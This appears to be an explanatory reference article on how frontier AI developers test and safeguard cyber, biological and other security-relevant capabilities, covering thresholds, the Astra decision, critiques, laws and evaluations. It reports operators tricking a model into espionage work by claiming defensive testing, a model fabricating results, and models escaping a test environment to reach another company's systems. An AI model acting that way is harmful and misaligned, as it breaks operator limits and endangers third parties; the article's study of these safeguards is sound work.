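# Safeguards for national-security-relevant capabilities in frontier AI models

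## What makes an AI capability relevant to security

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. In 2026, they include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. Models that draft letters and write software can also find and exploit flaws in other people's software, weaken encryption, help with biological work and analyze intelligence for armies and spy agencies. As safeguards, developers (the companies that train these models and decide how to release them) can test a model before release, filter what users ask and receive, vet the people who get the strongest versions, guard the model against theft, withhold dangerous findings and write limits into government contracts.

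Until 2025, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the hackers known to misuse language models mostly used them as assistants to write better phishing emails, translate text or research targets. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the company's coding tool to do most of the work of an espionage campaign. Nine months later the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

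### How a model reaches its users

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer.

Most of the leading American developers therefore keep their models' weights private. Users send requests over the internet to servers that the company controls, so the company can monitor traffic, block requests, close accounts or withdraw the model altogether, as happened in June 2026. Moonshot instead planned to make Kimi K3 an open-weight model by publishing its weights for anyone to download. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can't monitor how that copy is used or recall it, and a user with modest skill can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

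A model by itself only produces output. Surrounding software can turn it into an AI agent, which takes in information from its environment, uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary recommendations from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, gives a similar definition. It uses the term "SI agents" because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026).

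### Two tests

A capability is relevant to security if it meets two conditions. First, the model must add materially to what an actor could do without it. Second, the act it makes possible or much easier must be one that could harm or defend a state, its infrastructure or many people.

Specialists call the quantity in the first test "uplift". Methods for measuring it are still unsettled, and in late November the US standards agency, NIST, was still seeking public comment on a first draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is hard to measure partly because it is a comparison, so it depends on who is using the model and what other resources they have. A model may transform what a novice can do and add nothing to a state laboratory. The baseline also changes. Once a free open-weight model can do a task, a closed model that does it equally well adds little,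 and one company achieves less by restricting its model, though the capability is just as dangerous. Developers try to settle in advance how much uplift counts as "material" by setting capability thresholds.

The second test distinguishes security relevance from ordinary dual use. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, or both good and bad ones, and by that standard nearly everything a language model does is dual use. Most security-relevant capabilities fit this definition, but very few of the capabilities that fit it are relevant to security. Translation, for example, is useful to both tourists and spies. However, an intelligence service with its own linguists gains convenience from a translation model and seldom a power it lacked, and a more accurate translation rarely endangers anyone.

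Offensive content falls outside the definition too ("offensive" here means upsetting, not related to attack, as in cybersecurity). A racist tirade or a gory story may break a company's rules, but it doesn't enable readers to do anything new. Dangerous output, however, can look bland. One striking result of 2026 was a remark about the symmetries of a lattice, which a filter for offensive language would not have flagged.

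### Four cases

Finding software flaws passes both tests most clearly. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American assessment from July 2026 that compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The best closed models achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The testers also built a simulated corporate network and a 32-step attack on it that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest closed models completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten, and Kimi K3 in one. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so these figures measure the models' ability rather than what an ordinary customer would get.

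Real campaigns have so far relied on unpatched systems and default passwords, and the tools in the 2025 espionage campaign were unsophisticated and largely open source. The uplift in that campaign came from the model's labour. It worked on roughly thirty organisations, with human operators stepping in at only a few decision points. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full attempt at a simulated enterprise attack at about £65. An actor who could already manage one intrusion can now try many at once, so the first test has to cover volume as well as new knowledge.

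Nobody doubts that an engineered disease could harm many people, but there is dispute about how much an AI model would help someone create one. A model that only restates a textbook adds nothing to what a library provides, while one that tells a person with little training which change to make to a virus, or why an experiment failed, might help a great deal. That person would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which text can't supply. A biological capability is therefore relevant to security when it removes an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped someone, and a high score on a biology exam is poor evidence that it does.

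Attacks on cryptography show why the tests apply to an ability rather than a single result. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks developed by its Mythos Preview model. The more dramatic one was against HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. After HAWK had survived two years of expert review, the model took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in computing charges to find a previously unexploited symmetry in the lattice underlying the scheme. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The model gave clear uplift to the person running the experiment, who knew theoretical computer science but did not specialise in lattice cryptography.

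Nobody uses HAWK, however. The second attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones against AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but it works only on a version with seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling, and the attacker must first get 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted, which is infeasible. Neither result put anyone's data at risk. If the definition applied to individual results, both would fail the second test and a developer could disregard them. But the same skill could put data at risk if applied to a system in use. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

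The fourth case strains the definition. Data brokers sell records of where phones have been, often without names attached. If a phone is at one address at night and one office during the day, someone can usually identify its owner by combining the record with other data. The method is publicly known, and each purchase may be lawful. A patient analyst can do this for one phone, but an AI agent could do it for a whole city. As with hacking, the uplift is in volume. Whether this harms many people depends almost entirely on who gets the list. An advertiser is a nuisance, but a government looking for everyone who attended a protest, or a foreign service looking for a rival's intelligence officers, is a threat. The capability passes both tests, but no single answer from the model need look dangerous.

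### Why removing an ability has a cost

Mythos Preview found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, which are shared collections of code that other programs use to encrypt data. All of the flaws were programmers' mistakes, not faults in the mathematics. To find such a mistake, a model reads the code, looks for an input the programmer did not foresee, and runs the program on it to see whether it fails. If it does, the model writes a short script that triggers the failure every time.

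An attacker can use a script that exploits a fault in a software library to attack machines that use the library. The library's maintainers can use the same script to confirm the fault and, after writing a fix, to test whether it holds. Attackers and maintainers do the same work to get the script working. If a developer trained a model to be bad at that work, both would lose its help, and only the attacker could be counted on to look for another tool.

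OpenAI and Anthropic backed an August 2026 open letter stating that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses "that have accumulated for years" (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry to find software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. When Anthropic's models went offline in June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

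Attackers still have a timing advantage, because they can use a flaw the day they find it, while defenders have to write a patch and then persuade everyone to install it. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, a head start would help defenders a good deal, which is the reasoning behind giving the strongest cyber models to vetted users first.

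### Four routes to harm

A security-relevant capability can do damage by four routes, and a safeguard that closes one may be useless against another.

*Misuse by an outside user* occurs when someone with ordinary access gets the model to do harm. The operators of the 2025 campaign told Anthropic's model that it was doing defensive security testing, then had it do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. They broke into only a small number of their targets, partly because the model fabricated results, which they had to check by hand. The operators were state-backed, but this was still outside misuse because they used the product through ordinary access. The safeguards against such misuse are refusals, classifiers (smaller automated systems that flag or block dangerous requests and answers), usage monitoring and user vetting.

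If a hacker or an employee copies a model's weights, the thief effectively has a private open-weight model, and none of the filters on the developer's servers apply. Only the developer's internal security can prevent this, by tightly limiting who and what can access the weights and how data can leave its systems.

An AI capability can become a security concern when the model exceeds its instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody directed and that breach the explicit or implicit limits set by its operator. If an agent obeys commands that an outsider has hidden in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed and class it as outside misuse. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment it believed was sealed, had obtained credentials, found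 a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Much of the press wrote that the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that the models did what OpenAI had told them to do, which was to find complex paths through a computer system, and that the failure lay with the people who removed the safeguards and did not properly seal the environment. Their point about blame is fair, but the event still fits the agencies' definition because nobody had directed the models to Hugging Face. Under either reading, the remedy is containment: minimal access, isolated environments, monitoring and a fast way to shut an agent down.

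A state customer misuses a model when it buys access openly and then uses the model for something that the developer forbids or that wrongs the people affected, such as mass identification from location data. Vetting does not help, because the customer is who it claims to be. Filters help little if the government runs the model on its own closed networks. The law may not help either, since the use may be legal. The remaining safeguards are use limits, which are rules in a company's contracts and policies that forbid a customer a given use, and whatever oversight courts and legislatures provide.

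### The bodies that judge models

In the United States, the AI industry's main point of contact for government testing is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It took over from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on its earlier assessments, and had its current name by October 2026. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the kinds of risk the center concentrates on.

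Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release and works with developers to strengthen their safeguards. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it changed its name to reflect a focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, as ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* reported.

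The National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence service, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it has an interest in both breaking and securing systems. Under the June 2026 executive order, its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", which the government may ask to examine before release. The framework is voluntary. The decision is based on a classified benchmark that measures only advanced cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking would not qualify even if it could help design a pathogen or identify everyone in a crowd.

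## Capability thresholds that trigger safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, set in advance, at which the developer must apply specified safeguards before going further. Setting both the threshold and the safeguards early matters because a company with a finished model and a launch date has strong reasons to decide that the model is safe enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published such policies.

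A test score is only evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold, not the threshold itself. Capability thresholds also differ from the compute thresholds that some laws use to decide which models they cover. Compute thresholds are based on the number of calculations used in training, which is at best a rough guide to what a model can do.

### The parts of the rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy from December 2023, has the four parts a working rule needs: a description of a capability, a way to gather evidence that a model has it, required safeguards, and a decision-maker.

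The description of a capability threshold starts from a threat model, an account of how someone could use the capability to do harm. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Three areas qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

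OpenAI first runs automated tests to assess whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may have crossed that line. If doubt remains, it can commission slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks staged by human experts. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since users may later find ways to improve its performance. It bases its finding on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence rather than on any single score.

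An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews that evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board of directors can reverse that decision.

### High and Critical

OpenAI sets two levels in each area. The table gives the operative wording for the two areas that matter most to national security.

| | High | Critical |
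|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | With no human help, the model develops working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or it plans and carries out new attack strategies given only "a high level desired goal" |
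| Biology and chemistry | The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | The model enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the full engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model and protect it against misuse before external release; for cyber, also guard against the model's own unauthorised actions before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

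A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a hardened system is one with strong defences. A model at the High threshold makes familiar kinds of harm easier or more frequent, while one at the Critical threshold makes possible a kind of harm with no ready precedent. A model that let a small gang run well-known attacks against hundreds of ordinary companies would count as High. A model that got into one well-defended power-grid system through an undiscovered flaw is harder to classify, because the first Critical test requires "many" such systems and OpenAI doesn't say how many that is. The second test might cover this case if the model had worked out the whole attack itself and the strategy was new.

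The biology threshold uses a fixed 2021 baseline, so it does not rise as free models improve. A model that helps a novice make a known pathogen is classified as High even if a free competing model provides the same help.

OpenAI ties most of its High safeguards to release because the danger at that level comes mainly through users, and an unreleased model has few of them. Protection against theft has to start earlier. A Critical cyber model can do damage before release. An employee could misuse it, a thief could copy its weights, or the model could break out of a test environment and attack other systems, including OpenAI's own. Critical safeguards therefore apply during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

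In its April 2025 revision of the framework, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which had played no part in decisions. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study weapons development without classified information. It also removed persuasion from the framework and left political manipulation to its usage policies.

### Feats and consequences

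Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links each capability threshold to a set of security and misuse protections called an AI Safety Level. In the May 2025 version, the lower weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The higher threshold was the ability to substantially strengthen the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Cyber operations had no formal threshold, though Anthropic listed them as a capability it would investigate. In February 2026 the company reorganised the policy to separate the measures it would take whatever its rivals did from those it recommended to the whole industry. It also softened an earlier pledge to pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

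Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached the cyber or weapons level if it would help attackers enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. That version also added a level for harmful manipulation, an area OpenAI had removed from its own framework a few months earlier.

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by the tasks a model can complete, while Google DeepMind defines its own by the harm that could result. A laboratory can test whether a model completes a task, such as writing a working exploit against a hardened browser. Expected harm is closer to what matters, but estimating it requires guessing how many attackers would use the model and how well defenders would respond. Two careful companies could therefore get the same test scores for the same model and still disagree about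 whether it had reached a threshold.

### The Astra decision

OpenAI applied its Critical level for the first time in August 2026. Based on several days of internal tests on an unreleased model called Astra, along with expert assessments, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. OpenAI tightened its security controls, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

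By 1 September, OpenAI no longer doubted that Astra met the threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the model did so by building working attacks from previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. It also states OpenAI's view that its new safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". On 3 September, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, its first at the Critical level according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Only a small group of testers initially had access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

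The release came 27 days after the first warning and two days after the formal finding. OpenAI's rules allow it to release a model with a Critical finding once it judges the remaining risk low enough, and it had built and tested the safeguards while the classification was still in doubt. A model can also be classified at different levels in different areas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry and found it below High in self-improvement.

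#### Why "cannot rule out" is the stricter trigger

Safeguards can be required either once a developer has shown that a model has crossed a capability threshold or whenever the developer cannot rule that out. If tests leave a one-in-five chance that the model has crossed the threshold, only the second rule requires the developer to act. Under that rule, the developer must show that the model is below the threshold to proceed without the safeguards, so uncertainty can slow it down.

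Putting the burden there makes technical sense because tests tend to underestimate models. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers have not found the right way to bring it out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, explains that certain evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has. A model that cannot solve easy exercises is unlikely to manage a real attack, but many models that can solve them would still fail at one.

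When developers apply safeguards as a precaution, they may spend months guarding a model that turns out to be harmless, and legitimate users may face restrictions they didn't need. OpenAI's High classification of Astra in biology was precautionary, and the company noted that further laboratory studies might change it. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution in May 2025, when it applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed it.

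Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the Critical precautions extend to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach that level. The framework does not state "cannot rule out" as a trigger. That stricter wording appears in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as a description of what OpenAI has done in the past "out of an abundance of caution". OpenAI could therefore stop applying the stricter standard without amending either document.

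#### Did OpenAI follow its own text?

The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards of a Critical standard, which the framework itself did not define. In August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue. OpenAI can reasonably argue that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, and that the new controls could count as the missing specification. But it wrote that specification in a few weeks, after it already had the model, and then judged for itself that it had met it, which setting rules in advance is supposed to prevent.

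OpenAI had also written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before OpenAI had updated the framework.

### The promised new framework

On 18 August, between the warning and the finding, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the framework will "evolve" and describes a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing text. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) calls the change a rewrite. OpenAI plans to combine monitoring, alignment (making a model behave as intended) and security measures during both training and release.

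July's Hugging Face incident explains much of the change. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A threshold doesn't protect against that mistake, because the safeguards never start if the developer wrongly believes a model is below it. Monitoring all models during training partly solves this problem because it doesn't depend on classifying them correctly. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

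OpenAI does not appear to have replaced its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. The entries on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include a revised specification for model behavior and a system for stopping AI workloads, but no new framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI posted on 18 November, describes protections for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI has therefore published parts of the broader approach, but the thresholds it applied to Astra still come from the April 2025 framework.

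### Marking one's own homework

Critics object that developers set their own thresholds, assess their own models against them and change them when they like. Some evidence supports each part of this complaint.

Much of the discretion lies in choosing the test scores. The Astra system card says that setting an indicative threshold "is difficult" for three of the four tests OpenAI now uses to look for Critical biological ability. The company chose provisional numbers after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. This is a sensible approach when nobody knows the right answer, but a somewhat different number could be just as easy to defend and produce a different classification.

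As for grading, OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms and may overrule them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team behind the assessments in July 2026, weeks before the Astra finding. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

A company and its critics can read the same framework revision differently. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for judging whether a risk has been sufficiently reduced. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the clearer structure and the new attention to models misbehaving inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards didn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that a protection works, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".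 The Astra decision partly supports this criticism. OpenAI stated publicly that it considered the risk sufficiently reduced, but the framework contains no figure or fixed standard that outsiders could use to check that judgement.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Outside assessors make it harder to hide a poor result, but the chief executive or a delegate still decides under the framework.

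### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI tried to measure what the published policies commit companies to. They turned practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria and scored all twelve frameworks against each. The four groups of criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

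Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices their peers already use. The gap between the median and this combined best score was widest in governance, at 20 per cent against 75. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

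These percentages show whether Stelling and colleagues found a commitment in a company's documents, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. The criteria come from one risk-management scheme, so a company that organised its safety work differently could lose marks for that alone. The scheme's lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 revision and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its ranking is less useful than its finding that most companies reserve the right to act "as appropriate" on matters as serious as pausing development, because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded that way.

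### The case for flexibility

Companies have reasons to avoid rigid rules, partly because tests become outdated quickly. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploit-writing, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. A rule that automatically classified the model from that score would have relied on a bad measurement. A score can also understate a model's capability if the model refuses to answer questions that it could have answered. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be practical while the science is this uncertain.

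Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. The reasoning is that once a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere, restricting it in one more model burdens honest users and protects few people.

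That reasoning is sound for a single company but less so for an industry. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several developers measure themselves against one another, their standards can fall together. OpenAI's promise to stay above its rival would slow this decline but not stop it, because OpenAI could lower its own standards as its rival's fell and still stay slightly ahead. The clause also partly undoes the fixed 2021 baseline, since the safeguards attached to the threshold can change even if the threshold doesn't.

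A developer needs discretion to interpret a strange test result, but it needs less discretion to decide what the consequences should be once a model has crossed a capability threshold.

### Legal duties to publish

Governments have begun to require these previously voluntary documents by law. Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has required large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

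New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The states differ most visibly in their deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident, which will be 72 hours in New York and is generally 15 days in California.

The European Union's Code of Practice sets more requirements for the content of developers' frameworks than California and New York do. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the code as one way to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that satisfies specified risk-management criteria, so a regulator sees more than the public summary. California and New York rely more on disclosure, and leave the public and state officials to hold companies to what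 they have written. None of the three sets the capability threshold itself.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's response to the Californian and European rules. Its upper two tiers for cyber and biology closely follow the wording of the High and Critical tiers in the older Preparedness Framework. But it covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. It also covers manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework, though OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no tiers for it. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to the new framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

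OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under California's law, but when it published that document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The Preparedness Framework tells OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model. The Frontier Governance Framework has no such instruction, though it bars deployment when the remaining risk is too high. If OpenAI ignored the halt instruction, California might struggle to show that the company had broken the framework the law covers. Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to put fewer firm promises in that framework.

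## Testing what a model can do

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try to get the most out of it. Developers use the results to judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. A safeguard evaluation measures how well a model's protections stop misuse. A model that shows alarming skill in a capability evaluation can still be hard to misuse once its protections are on.

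Testing methods range from written exams, which a developer can run on every new version of a model, to laboratory trials with human volunteers. The cheaper methods tend to be less direct tests of the harm people are worried about.

### Question sets

The quickest test is a list of questions with known answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, has a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Each describes a laboratory scenario and offers four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Human virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model scored 55.8 per cent.

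A score like that shows a model has specialist knowledge and can apply it to a written problem. It doesn't show that a novice in a laboratory could use the answers, because the novice may describe the problem badly or lack the skill to carry out the fix.

Tests of similar skills can also give different results. Astra was assessed against OpenAI's High threshold in biology with four question sets, and it passed the indicative score on three. On the fourth, which covers errors in published laboratory protocols, it scored at most 45 per cent. The indicative score was 54 per cent, set by the stronger performers among 19 scientists with PhDs. A developer that used only that test would have had less reason for caution. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the tests that Astra passed, because models may now do too well on them for the scores to be informative.

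### Hands-on cyber benchmarks

Hacking is easier to test directly than biology because the whole act takes place on computers. In a "capture the flag" task, the tester hides a secret string of text where only a successful attack can reach it, so nobody has to judge whether the attack worked. According to the AI Security Institute, no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives 68.6 per cent for the same model in a later comparison. GPT-5.5 scored higher, but by less than the margin of error, so a gap of a few points between models is weak evidence that one is more capable.

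Astra's perfect score came from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, and must write an attack. It can earn credit for 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution. It gets five attempts, and a single attempt that achieves code execution earns full marks for that flaw. A score of 100 per cent therefore means that Astra achieved code execution on every flaw in at least one of five attempts, but not necessarily in all of them. ExploitBench also doesn't test whether the model can find flaws, which is a large part of a real attack.

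Some of Astra's score may reflect memory of published flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different, published flaw in the same software and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore assembled a new test set of 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On this set, Astra achieved code execution far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days. As OpenAI noted, these results reflect the access it gives to vetted defenders, so an ordinary customer would get less from the model.

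Another OpenAI test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 targets inspired by software in the company's own systems. All but one of the flaws in these targets were zero-days, so Astra is very unlikely to have memorised the answers. Astra broke into 10 of the targets, and Sol broke into one.

UK AISI also uses short cyber tasks to track the pace of progress. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this "time horizon" was 16 minutes. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded that trend. But only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them, so the tasks were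 too short to show how much the models had improved.

### Simulated networks

An attacker who breaks into one machine usually has to cross several others to reach anything valuable. To test whether a model can do this, UK AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts inside the network without any passwords, and has to find flaws, steal credentials and move from one machine to the next. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. By May, a newer version of the same model had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

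Both networks were small and undefended, so UK AISI built harder ones in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped its last one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all of its runs.

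The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives several reasons why this doesn't prove that anyone can now break into a real company. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave it a head start. No security team was watching either. Staff at a real company might notice an intruder and cut off its access, so a careless attack that works in the simulation could fail there. The result is still strong evidence that the model can plan and carry out a long attack without human help.

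### Expert-led assessments

In the most direct test of whether Astra could attack real software, OpenAI's experts asked it to use previously unknown flaws to break into a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer). The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. Astra had web access and could use up to 64 subordinate agents.

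Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. In the kernel test, Astra got from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

An exploit that runs on current software is strong evidence of a model's capability, but the assessment covered only one browser and one operating system, and OpenAI's own staff ran it. The company has withheld the product names and attack details to protect systems that may still be unpatched, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

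### Trials with and without the model

All of these methods measure what a model can do by itself. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who use a model with similar people who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of this kind in a working laboratory. Novices attempted viral reverse genetics, which means producing a virus from copies of its genetic material. Some could use language models, while others had only the internet. To succeed, a participant had to grow cells, assemble the genetic material and produce the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three steps, as did five of the 76 without them.

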